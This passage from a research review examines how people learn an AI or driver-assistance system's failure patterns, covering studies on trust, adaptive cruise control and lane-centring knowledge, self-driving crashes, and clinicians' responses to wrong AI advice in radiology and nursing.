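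The ranking applies only to the models of 2024, because a new model has a different error boundary. The way people generalise probably changes more slowly, although Vafa and colleagues point out that it may also shift as users get to know language models better.

People also seem to expect an AI to perform more evenly across topics than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. Participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less across topics than a person's. Someone with that expectation has little reason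 to look for weaknesses in a system that has done well so far.

### When failures on easy tasks made little difference

If people count such failures heavily, they should also be less willing to pay for a system that fails on easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

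Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid exactly what the chance was worth. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But the difference between the average bid after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and after errors on hard ones (25 cents) was not statistically significant.

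This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | What participants saw | What the researchers measured | Result after easy or unreasonable failures, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Raux, maths | One failure by ChatGPT | Stated chance of success on another problem | Fell about 5 points further |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting | Three helpful and two unhelpful answers | Choice of a free link to the chatbot | 39%, compared with 49% |
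| Anthis and colleagues, bids | One, three or five failures in ten | Money bid to use the tool | 23 cents, compared with 25 (not significant) |
| Anthis and colleagues, survey | The same | Change in how useful people expected AI to be | Less favourable (p = 0.036) |

The results in the first and third rows differ less than they appear to. With a reward of 50 cents, believing the tool is 5 percentage points less likely to succeed should lower a bid by 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Bids were also an insensitive measure of belief. Someone who expected the tool to repeat its success rate in the demonstration would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, but actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves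 as well as the tool.

An average bid also doesn't show whether people had worked out where the tool fails. A participant who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

The two research groups largely agree about beliefs. Anthis and colleagues found a difference in their survey of how useful people expect AI to be, and they cite a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed on tasks described as easy. In one of 63 exploratory comparisons, Anthis and colleagues also found that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. This may mean that people who follow AI more closely are no longer surprised by such failures, but it needs a separate test.

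Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing *alignment*, how well a system's pattern of failures matches what the user expected, from *clarity*, how sure the user is about what the system can and can't do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does. In the diagram experiment, failures on simple diagrams were poorly aligned with expectations but as easy to notice as failures on complex ones. If clarity matters more than alignment, the two kinds of failure should have had similar effects on bids.

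The researchers proposed this distinction after seeing their results, and they suggest testing it with failures that depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels. The experiments described earlier already provide some evidence. When Li and Steyvers reversed an AI's confidence scores, the resulting pattern was simple but contrary to expectation, and many participants had still not learned it after fifty trials. Users can therefore learn a strange pattern, but they may need to see more cases first.

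Drivers do not expect adaptive cruise control (ACC) to miss a motorcycle in broad daylight, since any driver would have seen it. A driver who experiences this failure once, without explanation, may conclude that the system is hopeless. A driver who knows that the radar covers a limited area understands the failure and can keep using ACC in other situations.

### Order, timing and severity

The same failure can also affect users differently depending on when it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified as harmful or harmless. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. The AI made one mistake, a false alarm about a harmless image, which came first,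 last or at a random point. A comparison group saw no mistakes. A separate group of 117 people had rated how severe each false alarm would be.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. The participants had all seen the same number of correct classifications and no more than one error, so most of the difference came from how they weighed that error. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some who saw the mistake first said the correct answers that followed had won them over.

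In the military scenario, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media scenario, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. This difference isn't enough to conclude that timing matters only when the stakes are high, because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people and the overall analysis found no significant effect of the scenario. The combined effect of severity and timing also weakened (p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistakes. Participants rated their trust directly after the last image, so the study didn't measure how long the effect of a late mistake lasts.

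Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether early or late failures do more damage. Freel and colleagues cite one with robots in which a failure at the end damaged trust most, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors did more damage at the start. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which people whose first impression of an AI was good later predicted its performance more accurately. A bad start may therefore leave users with a worse mental model as well as less trust. The summary doesn't give a cause, but one possibility is that people who stop paying attention to a system after an early failure have fewer chances to learn what it does well.

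The severity of a failure matters when deciding whether to rely on a system, but it is separate from the chance of failure. In the rule given earlier, a severe mistake raises A, the loss from accepting a wrong output, but does not by itself lower p, the chance that the system is right. A user who also takes a severe failure as a sign that the system fails often counts severity twice and will override the system more than necessary.

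People find it hard to separate an AI's ability to detect people from its ability to judge danger, even when instructed to. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked people to rate an AI that highlights people near railway tracks. Participants watched a video explaining that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge whether anyone was in danger. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants rated 48 short image sequences in which the AI had found everyone, missed someone who was hard to see, or missed someone in plain sight. Müller made the highlights by hand to control each kind of mistake.

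Across the three experiments, people's position relative to the tracks influenced ratings most. How easy a missed person was to see also mattered, but less. Someone deciding whether the railway should use the system is right to worry more about a missed person on the tracks. But if the detector works only from a person's appearance, it is just as likely to miss a similar person on the platform. An evaluator who remembers only the dangerous misses will look for the failure pattern in where people were instead of how they looked.

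### Carrying expectations to other tasks and systems

Users also generalise from a failure to parts of the system that had nothing to do with it. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people simulated rides in a self-driving car that explained its actions. Each participant saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, but its explanation was correct in one, right about the action but wrong about the reason in another, and wrong about both in the third.

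Participants rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanation was wrong, especially when they thought the situation could cause harm. This may be a reasonable inference. If a car reports that it braked for a cyclist when it braked for a pedestrian, it may have misidentified the pedestrian. It may equally have driven on correct information while separate software produced the wrong explanation. A passenger can't tell which happened, although the two possibilities should lead to very different expectations for the next ride. The participants, many of them students, saw the different versions of each situation in a single session, which probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on the road.

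Expectations also carry over between tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), cited earlier for how often people left their ratings unchanged, reports an experiment designed to study this. The same simulated AI had a different fixed accuracy for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. A participant who ended one task with a rating 10 points higher than another participant's typically began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. So if a run of bad grammar corrections leaves one user's rating 20 points below another's, the first user will probably start travel planning with a rating 6 to 8 points lower.

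Experience with the previous task may not explain all of that link. People with a greater general tendency to trust automation also started with higher expectations, and they may give high ratings throughout. Some carry-over is also reasonable, since a language model may well have similar strengths in related tasks. But participants were slow to correct a misplaced starting point. Within each task, they changed their ratings in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the statistical benchmark. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate were also more likely to accept its output.

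A failure can even affect how people treat systems made by someone else. Biswas and colleagues describe experiments by Richardson and colleagues in which people became less willing to use prediction algorithms after an unrelated one had performed poorly. In experiments by Manoli and colleagues, people who had seen one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general. This effect was weaker when people had seen a human behave the same way and were judging other humans.

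If an AI dictation program garbles a doctor's notes, she may start out distrusting her hospital's AI X-ray program too. That distrust would not help her decide which X-rays to recheck, and a trainer who asked only about her experience with the X-ray program would not discover the source of her distrust.

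## What drivers learn from experience with driver assistance

Most of the experiments described so far gave people all their failures in one sitting. Someone who buys a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) instead gets months of practice on roads they choose, and sees a failure only when traffic happens to produce one. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which drivers named this kind of trial and error as one of their preferred ways to learn about driver assistance. However, drivers can learn this way only about the limits they encounter.

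### Which limits show up in ordinary driving

A driver will discover a limit in ordinary use if the situation occurs on their usual roads, the system's response is easy to notice, and they leave the system on long enough to see it. Bends often meet all three conditions. The driver can feel the car speed up when adaptive cruise control (ACC) loses track of the vehicle ahead. On a curved ramp, ACC may instead slow the car because it mistakes a truck in the next lane for one in its own. These responses are usually harmless, and a driver who has felt one several times on the same bend has learned that the system tends to fail there.

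Drivers will find it hard to learn from experience how adaptive cruise control (ACC) handles a slow motorcycle that comes into view when the car ahead changes lanes, because many will rarely meet one. They come up behind stopped vehicles every day, but a driver who always brakes early for a queue never sees that ACC may not detect stopped vehicles correctly.

Lane centring steers the car to keep it in the middle of the lane. A driver with their hands on the wheel can feel it falter or stop steering where the markings are faded, which may happen on any worn road. Misleading markings, such as an old line that roadworks have left beside a new one, are rarer. The car may follow the wrong line smoothly, so the driver has nothing to notice until it starts to leave the lane. Most of the studies below tested ACC alone, so what drivers learn about lane centring is less certain.

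Pradhan and colleagues sorted edge cases for ACC into routine and rare ones. The routine cases included roundabouts, groups of cyclists and a motorcyclist cutting in. The rare ones included a swerving vehicle ahead, a cement truck, a sharp bend, and a stopped truck that comes into view when the vehicle ahead changes lanes. For someone who lives on a mountain road, though, sharp bends would be routine. To judge what a driver has probably learned already, a trainer should therefore ask where they drive as well as for how long.

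Many owners of cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) don't know its limits, even ones that are easy to notice. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023) reviews earlier surveys, including one by Larsson in 2012 in which about 30% of 130 Volvo owners did not know that ACC has difficulty with curves and roundabouts. In 2009, Dickie and Boyle found that only 42% of ACC owners knew the three limits they asked about. In 2021, DeGuzman and Donmez found that 47% of owners still had false beliefs about ACC, such as that it has no difficulty on winding roads or when approaching a stationary vehicle. The surveys used different questions, so the percentages don't show whether owners' knowledge has improved or worsened.

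### Repeated drives on one route

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) followed fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). They read the owner's manual and then drove a test car with ACC along the same route ten times within two months. Much like a daily commute, this gave them plenty of practice but little variety.

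The drivers' learning, trust in ACC and acceptance of it all followed a *power law*, in which each doubling of practice, such as from one drive to two or from five to ten, brings the same proportional change. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, by which point the drivers had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours, and none declined afterwards.

But the drivers tended to forget limits they did not experience. Nothing on the route contradicted what they had read about these limits in the manual, but nothing gave them a reason to remember it either. Since their trust stayed high, a driver could finish the two months as comfortable with ACC as ever but less aware of its rarer failures than on the first day. A test given right after training would then overstate how well prepared the driver is later. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users of a system's limits from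 time to time.

The study included fifteen drivers on one route, so it can't show how quickly drivers forget a system's limits elsewhere. But it suggests that a driver who once knew about a limit may have forgotten it, especially if they have used the system without trouble since.

### Six months with a new car

Carney and colleagues followed people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) within the previous six weeks. Thirty-seven owners completed about six months of the study. They took the same test six times. It had eight questions on what ACC does and fifteen on its limits. Most questions were true or false, such as whether ACC will correctly detect a motorcycle that is not in the centre of the lane. For these, they also rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "no confidence" to "high confidence".

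| Week | Correct on functions | Correct on limits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

The owners understood ACC's functions from the start, so they had little left to learn there. Their average score on questions about its limits rose by 8.4 percentage points, a little more than one question out of fifteen. The rise was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), so chance could explain it. Nearly all of it came in the first eight weeks. The drivers on the fixed route also stopped improving early, after a few hours.

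Confidence rose by 13.5 points, far more than chance would explain. It kept rising after the scores had levelled off, gaining 3.9 points between weeks 8 and 24 while the score on limits gained 0.3. Uneventful trips may have made the owners surer of all their answers, including those that no trip had tested.

The researchers converted the four-point confidence scale to percentages, so "no confidence" became 25% and "moderate confidence" became 75%. An average of 84% therefore means that owners were typically between moderately and highly confident. Because these percentages are not probabilities, subtracting owners' test scores from them would not measure overconfidence. The change over time is more informative because it shows that confidence grew faster than knowledge.

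Part of the small gain in knowledge may have come from the study itself. The owners answered the same questions six times, and a question about motorcycles, for example, may have led some of them to look up the answer or watch for it on the road. Each week, the researchers also asked whether the car had done anything they did not understand and whether they had tried to find out why. Owners outside a study get no such prompts, so they may learn less. The test also covered a typical ACC system, although the owners had different cars, so someone whose car handled stopped vehicles well could have lost a point for an answer that was correct for that car.

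Owners differed widely, which the averages do not show. Carney and colleagues statistically sorted the owners into four groups by their final overall score and confidence. The starting values in the table are calculated from each group's final values and its reported change since the first test.

| Group at the end | Owners | Overall score, first test to last | Confidence, first test to last |
|---|---|---|---|
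| Strong knowledge, high confidence | 10 | 75.3% to 90.5% | 74.4% to 93.6% |
| Strong knowledge, lower confidence | 8 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 72.2% to 75.0% |
| Weak knowledge, high confidence | 12 | 70.6% to 67.0% | 71.3% to 89.8% |
| Weak knowledge, lower confidence | 7 | 62.8% to 51.6% | 62.2% to 71.1% |

The twelve owners with weak knowledge and high confidence are the most worrying. After six months they were almost as sure of their answers as the ten best-informed owners, and much surer than eight others who knew far more. If a dealer or trainer had asked owners how well they understood ACC and offered help to those who sounded unsure, they would have missed most of these twelve and helped some people who didn't need it.

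The table is weaker evidence about how people learn, because the researchers grouped owners by their final scores. Even if every change in score was random, owners who did well on the last test would tend to look as if they had improved, and those who did badly as if they had got worse. The table therefore doesn't prove that six months of driving damaged anyone's mental model, and Carney and colleagues could not tell why some owners improved and others did not.

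### Owners compared with trained drivers

These scores can be compared with those from the motorcycle experiment by Gaspar and colleagues, which used the same test. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) reports that 78 drivers learned how to switch on and adjust ACC, but only half received detailed information about its functions and limits. That half scored 93%, and the other half scored 66%.

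The new owners averaged 68.6% on their first test and 74.9% after six months. The later score was about a third of the way from the untrained group's score to the trained group's. The twelve owners who were confident but poorly informed scored 67.0%, hardly more than people whose training had covered only the controls.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of training. The researchers assigned people to the two groups using a screening questionnaire about their experience with ACC and understanding of it, not at random, so the trained group probably knew more before the training began. Even so, the trained drivers received only a modest amount of information in a single session, while the owners' small gain took weeks of driving.

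Carney and colleagues also wanted to know how the owners would drive. At the end of the six months, 27 of them drove the simulated highway from the earlier experiment, which included three situations in which ACC failed to respond:

- The car ahead drifted towards the shoulder, and ACC lost track of it and sped up. The owners reacted about as fast as the trained drivers and faster than the untrained ones.
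- The car ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle. The trained drivers reacted faster than the owners and the untrained drivers.
- The car ahead changed lanes and revealed a work zone. The trained drivers reacted faster than the untrained ones, and the owners did not differ significantly from either group.

The owners may have done well in the first situation because they had already met something like it. Cars ahead often move aside to turn off or stop, and an owner will have felt ACC speed up afterwards. Few will have come up behind a slow motorcycle with ACC on. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not record which situations had taught the owners what they knew. The study also did not include a simulator drive at the start, so it can't show whether six months of ownership changed how they reacted.

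In the earlier experiment, the untrained drivers, who knew less about ACC, mostly hesitated. They were as likely as the trained drivers to switch it off for the drifting car and the work zone, but less likely to do so for the motorcycle. When they did switch it off, they did so later in all three situations and came much closer to the obstacle. There were few collisions, but the untrained group had them more often. Drivers approached the work zone at 55 mph, so each second of delay brought them about 25 metres closer to it.

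Among these 27 owners, test scores did not predict reaction times in any of the three situations. When Carney and colleagues added the trained and untrained drivers from the earlier experiment, drivers with higher scores tended to react faster in all three.

The researchers attribute the lack of a correlation among the owners to the small sample. That is plausible, since a correlation among 27 people has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant. But the combined sample has its own weakness, because the trained drivers had learned about ACC's limits shortly before they drove and also differed from the others in previous experience. A difference between groups can produce a correlation across the whole sample even if scores don't predict reaction times within each group. The results support the claim that drivers with thorough, fresh knowledge react faster than drivers without it,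 but they don't show that an owner who scores 80% will brake sooner than one who scores 70%.

### Meeting rare edge cases on purpose

If owners learn little about rare limits because they seldom encounter them, arranging such encounters should help, and some evidence from real driving supports this. Carney and colleagues cite focus groups of recent car buyers, several of whom said they had learned most by experimenting with the system and running into edge cases. They also cite a 2020 study by Novakazi and colleagues, who combined driving data from 132 people with twelve interviews and concluded that situations that challenged drivers' understanding helped them correct it.

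Pradhan and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator with their sixteen novices. Each driver came four times, about a week apart, and met five planned situations per drive. Three were the same routine edge cases for all drivers, such as slow traffic or fog. Half the drivers also met two ordinary sights that didn't affect ACC, such as a bridge or a row of billboards, while the other half met two rare edge cases instead.

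The drivers took a knowledge test after every drive. The scoring took confidence into account, and the maximum was 15. Drivers who had encountered rare edge cases averaged 8.1, compared with 5.8 for the others. Both groups improved at a similar rate over the four sessions, but the drivers without rare edge cases needed all four to reach the level the other group had reached after one.

The drivers who met rare edge cases may have learned more because they saw ACC reach its limits more often, not because the cases were rare. They met five edge cases per drive instead of three, or 20 instead of 12 over the whole study. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving both groups the same number in future. The drivers were also not tested until after the first drive. With only eight people in each group, one group may have known more about ACC before the study began, which would also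 produce a gap that appeared at once and stayed about the same size.

A training session with five edge cases, some of them rare, seems to teach more than a session with three routine ones. The uncertainty about the cause matters less for planning a session than for theory, but it is still unclear whether trainers need to build the rare situations, which take more effort to design, or could use more routine ones instead.

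The drivers who learned more also found the drives harder. They rated mental demand at 3.5, compared with 1.9 in the other group, and effort at 34, compared with 21. Their drives included more odd situations, so these ratings don't prove that knowing about ACC's limits is tiring in itself. These drivers also trusted ACC less (3.6 compared with 4.7), and Pradhan and colleagues could not tell whether this was a sensible adjustment or an overreaction. The researchers suggest that trainers might introduce rare cases later, once novices have a basic mental model.

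The drivers' use of ACC is harder to interpret. Those who had met rare edge cases switched it off in 15.6% of routine edge cases, compared with 25.8% in the other group. They may have learned which routine situations ACC can handle. A worse possibility is that they came to see fog or slow traffic as minor after meeting an oncoming vehicle in their lane. Each group had only eight drivers, who switched ACC off roughly 15 times in the first group and 25 in the other, so one or two cautious drivers could account for much of the difference.

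In the rare edge cases, which Pradhan and colleagues had chosen because ACC couldn't handle them, drivers switched ACC off only 20.3% of the time. This rate doesn't show how often leaving ACC on was a mistake, because drivers could also respond by steering, and not every edge case leads to danger. It does show that a higher test score doesn't necessarily mean frequent overrides.

### Before and after a failure

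Regular use of adaptive cruise control (ACC) does not seem to prepare drivers for a stationary vehicle. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared people who already used ACC with people who did not. Twenty-six participants drove twice in a simulator, once with ACC and once without, and each time encountered a vehicle stopped in their highway lane. The risk of a collision was higher with ACC than without it for both regular users and newcomers.

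The regular users must have approached stopped vehicles many times in their own cars, but they had probably braked before they could see how ACC would respond. In the simulator, some of them presumably waited for it to act. The regular users' safety margins were strongly related to their beliefs about how ACC would behave in this situation.

The drivers' trust in ACC, by contrast, had no effect on how they reacted to the failure. The failure gave them a more accurate idea of what ACC does, but they trusted it as much as before.

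This differs from the result of Pradhan and colleagues, whose drivers trusted ACC less if they had met rare edge cases. The two studies are too small and too different to show which result is more typical. The first compared the same people before and after a failure, while Pradhan and colleagues compared two groups over four sessions, in which drivers met eight rare situations. Drivers may keep their trust after a single failure they can explain but lose some of it after a series of strange ones.

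Both studies nevertheless suggest that people can learn about a limit quickly once they have seen it. The difficulty is showing it to them safely. Some drivers learn about it on the road by crashing, while in a simulator they can wait too long, hit the stopped vehicle and remember it without being hurt.

### More capable assistance

Cars increasingly combine adaptive cruise control (ACC) with lane centring, and some can also change lanes or overtake automatically, although the driver must still supervise. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* reports a survey in China of 287 users of such systems, including Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot. They rated 49 statements about what the system could and could not do, many shown with a photo or video. Only 27 users, or 9%, had a relatively strong mental model of ACC and lane centring. Users generally knew little about what lane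 centring does or about the newer functions.

This seems worse than the result for the American owners, who answered almost 90% of questions about ACC's functions correctly. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests in different countries. But there is reason to expect more capable systems to be harder to learn. A driver can judge whether ACC is keeping a safe distance by looking only at the vehicle ahead, but to judge an automatic lane change, the driver also has to know which vehicles are beside and behind the car and what they are about to do.

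Manufacturers also tend to sell all the functions as one system with one name. If the car brakes sharply during a lane change, the driver may not know whether the part that follows traffic, the part that steers or the part that plans lane changes caused it. The driver therefore learns even less from a single failure than with ACC alone.

Long success with a system can also lead a driver to use it in places where that success is weak evidence of how it will perform. Krikorian (2026), in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, describes a crash in his Tesla while it was in Full Self-Driving mode on a residential route he had driven hundreds of times. Krikorian had once run Uber's self-driving car division, where his team trained people to intervene when a test car made a mistake. At first he used the mode by default only on highways, where markings are clear and traffic is predictable. Then he tried it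 on a local road, and it worked well enough that using it became a habit. He had used the system for three years without a crash when, during a turn, the steering wheel jerked and the car slowed unexpectedly. He took over, but the car hit a wall.

Krikorian knew far more than most drivers about how automated cars fail in general, but he had no specific reason to expect trouble at that turn. Even 300 faultless trips on that route would not have ruled out a failure rate of 1% (by the rule of three), and his highway driving was little evidence of how the car would handle turns on residential streets.

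Krikorian does not know what the system was doing when he crashed, or why, and he says he can't conclude that it caused the accident. He could decide to stop using it on local roads, but the crash gave him no failure pattern to watch for. A first-person account of one crash can't show how common this is, and Krikorian's memory of the event is incomplete. But the account does illustrate how a driver can experience a serious failure and learn almost nothing specific from it.

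He also writes that he had got used to monitoring the car instead of steering it, even though his hands were on the wheel. He cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using ACC. Knowing that ACC can miss a motorcycle doesn't help a driver who doesn't see the motorcycle in time. Anyone judging whether drivers are ready therefore has to consider their attention separately from their mental model.

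Crash records seldom show whether a driver was inattentive or trusted the car to handle the hazard. Krikorian recounts the fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla steered into a concrete median. The driver had about six seconds to react but never touched the wheel, and Tesla stated that the car's logs showed no action. The record could be the same for a driver who was looking elsewhere and one who saw the barrier but expected the car to steer away from it. Similarly, the official findings on the 2016 Florida crash show that the driver was disengaged for a long time, but not whether he believed the car could detect a crossing truck. Investigators would need evidence of what a driver had read, said or experienced before the crash to establish what he believed the car could do.

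Experiments can control what drivers know beforehand. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) studied *silent failures*, in which a system does the wrong thing without warning. In a simulator, 24 drivers rode in an automated car that overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. In each of eight automated drives, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider, and the driver had to steer away.

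In half of these drives, the driver and the system steered together, so the driver could continuously feel what the system was doing through the wheel. In the other half, the system steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. Drivers reacted sooner and stayed further from a collision when they shared the steering. They could probably feel the system begin to turn the wrong way because their hands were already working with or against it. Shared steering might also help drivers learn, because they would notice small disagreements that never become dangerous, but the experiment did not test this.

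George and colleagues found that drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what they had expected. Some drivers may have seen the motorcyclist early and felt no need to hurry, while others may have felt secure because they had not yet noticed the problem. Either way, a driver saying they feel in control is poor evidence that they will catch a failure quickly.

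The researchers had told the drivers that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, and every automated drive contained a failure, so the drivers had good reason to watch for one. They were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's student and research community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. A driver whose system has worked for three years would probably take longer to react, but we can't tell from this experiment how much longer.

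## What clinicians learn from experience with AI advice

Unlike a driver whose car steers towards a motorcyclist, a doctor who accepts an X-ray program's wrong "clear" gets no signal within seconds that something is wrong.

### When the truth arrives late or not at all

A missed cancer may be found months or years later, at the next screening or when the patient develops symptoms. By then the patient may have moved to another hospital, where the doctor who finds the cancer has no particular reason to tell the one who read the first scan. Even if the first doctor hears about the cancer, she can learn about the AI system from it only if she can find out what the system reported that day and whether she followed its advice.

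Treatment can also make it hard for a doctor to learn whether an AI system was right. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), heart failure and pneumonia cause many cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath, and they often occur together. If an AI system reports both pneumonia and heart failure, the doctor may treat both. When the patient recovers, the doctor can't tell which treatment worked, so a false report of pneumonia looks correct.

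Sometimes the best available check on a diagnosis is other doctors' opinion. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, compared an AI model with physicians at recognising acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. They treated the combined judgement of six or more physicians as the correct answer for each patient. By that standard, individual physicians were right 80.8% of the time and the AI 84.7%. A doctor who disagrees with the AI on a busy ward can't gather six colleagues to decide who was right, and the only diagnosis she finds if she checks later may be the one she entered herself.

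Clinicians who don't learn their patients' outcomes may treat an AI's agreement as confirmation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed their assessment, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Agreement from an accurate system is some evidence about the patient's condition, but it doesn't help a trainee learn where the system fails, because both may have made the same mistake.

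### What one reader sees of a screening system

In an invented example, an AI system checks 10,000 scans, of which 60 show a cancer.

| | Flagged by the system | Reported clear |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients with cancer | 50 | 10 |
| 9,940 healthy patients | 650 | 9,290 |

A clinician who reads 500 of these scans, chosen at random, can expect about 35 flags, of which two or three are cancers and about 32 are false alarms. Further tests soon show which flags were wrong, so she hears about nearly all the false alarms. On average, one cancer is missed per 1,000 scans, so there is about a 60% chance that her 500 scans contain no missed cancers. If clinicians learn of one in five of the cancers missed in scans they read, she has only about a 10% chance of hearing about one.

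Of the system's 660 errors, 650 are false alarms, so she will probably conclude that it errs only by overcalling (reporting disease that isn't there). But it also misses one cancer in six. If she starts to dismiss its flags, she will overlook that a flagged patient is about twelve times as likely to have cancer as the average patient screened. She will also lose the chance to catch the cancers it missed if she stops looking closely at the scans it reports as clear.

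Only about one clear report in 930 is wrong, so thoroughly rechecking them all would take a radiologist a great deal of work, but much less if she knew where to look. Suppose eight of the ten missed cancers lie behind the heart. To notice this from her own cases, she would have to hear of at least two misses, and she would need to read about 8,400 scans for an even chance of that. A department that traced all ten, for instance for a review meeting, would have enough cases to see what they had in common.

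Clinicians' experience with one system may also affect how they treat the next. A senior radiologist consulted for *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, said that many radiologists had bad experiences with computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software, and might therefore distrust AI. This is one person's observation, but it led the researchers to record how much experience each participant had with such tools.

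### What wrong advice does to clinicians' decisions

Researchers can make up for the missing outcomes by using past cases with an established diagnosis and including some wrong AI advice. Most such experiments measure how much the wrong advice harms clinicians' decisions, but they provide much less evidence on whether clinicians learn to expect it.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI or with AI that predicted the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, highlighted vital signs, or did both. They performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions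 were most misleading. The highlighted signs alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference.

Those percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the tool would help or harm on average. Morey and colleagues argue that an average would hide rare but severe failures.

The tool performed poorly on cases that nurses working alone handled easily. Nurses could use this pattern, because they can tell which cases seem easy to them, but anyone who assumes that what is easy for them is also easy for an AI would expect the opposite. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and ten cases gave them little chance to discover the pattern. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the harm that misleading predictions can do to people new to a tool,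 but it can't show how nurses would respond after using the tool for a year.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious it looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

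This gap probably overstates the harm compared with reading without AI advice, because the right suggestions may have raised accuracy while the wrong ones lowered it. Some of the errors may also have made no difference to patients. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, groups categories 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant because of what they mean for the patient's care.

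The mammography experiment used no real AI system, so the errors in the suggestions revealed no real weakness that the radiologists could have discovered. If the radiologists learned anything from the first ten mammograms, it was to rely on the suggestions. But ten correct suggestions in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 26%. In the next 40 mammograms, 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

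A wrong "clear" from the AI can also make a radiologist look less carefully. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie news report on another experiment, says the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% but fell to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. In those cases, their eyes also rested on the images less often and for less time. Looking less carefully makes learning harder too, because a radiologist who never hears the outcome can discover a miss only by seeing the cancer herself.

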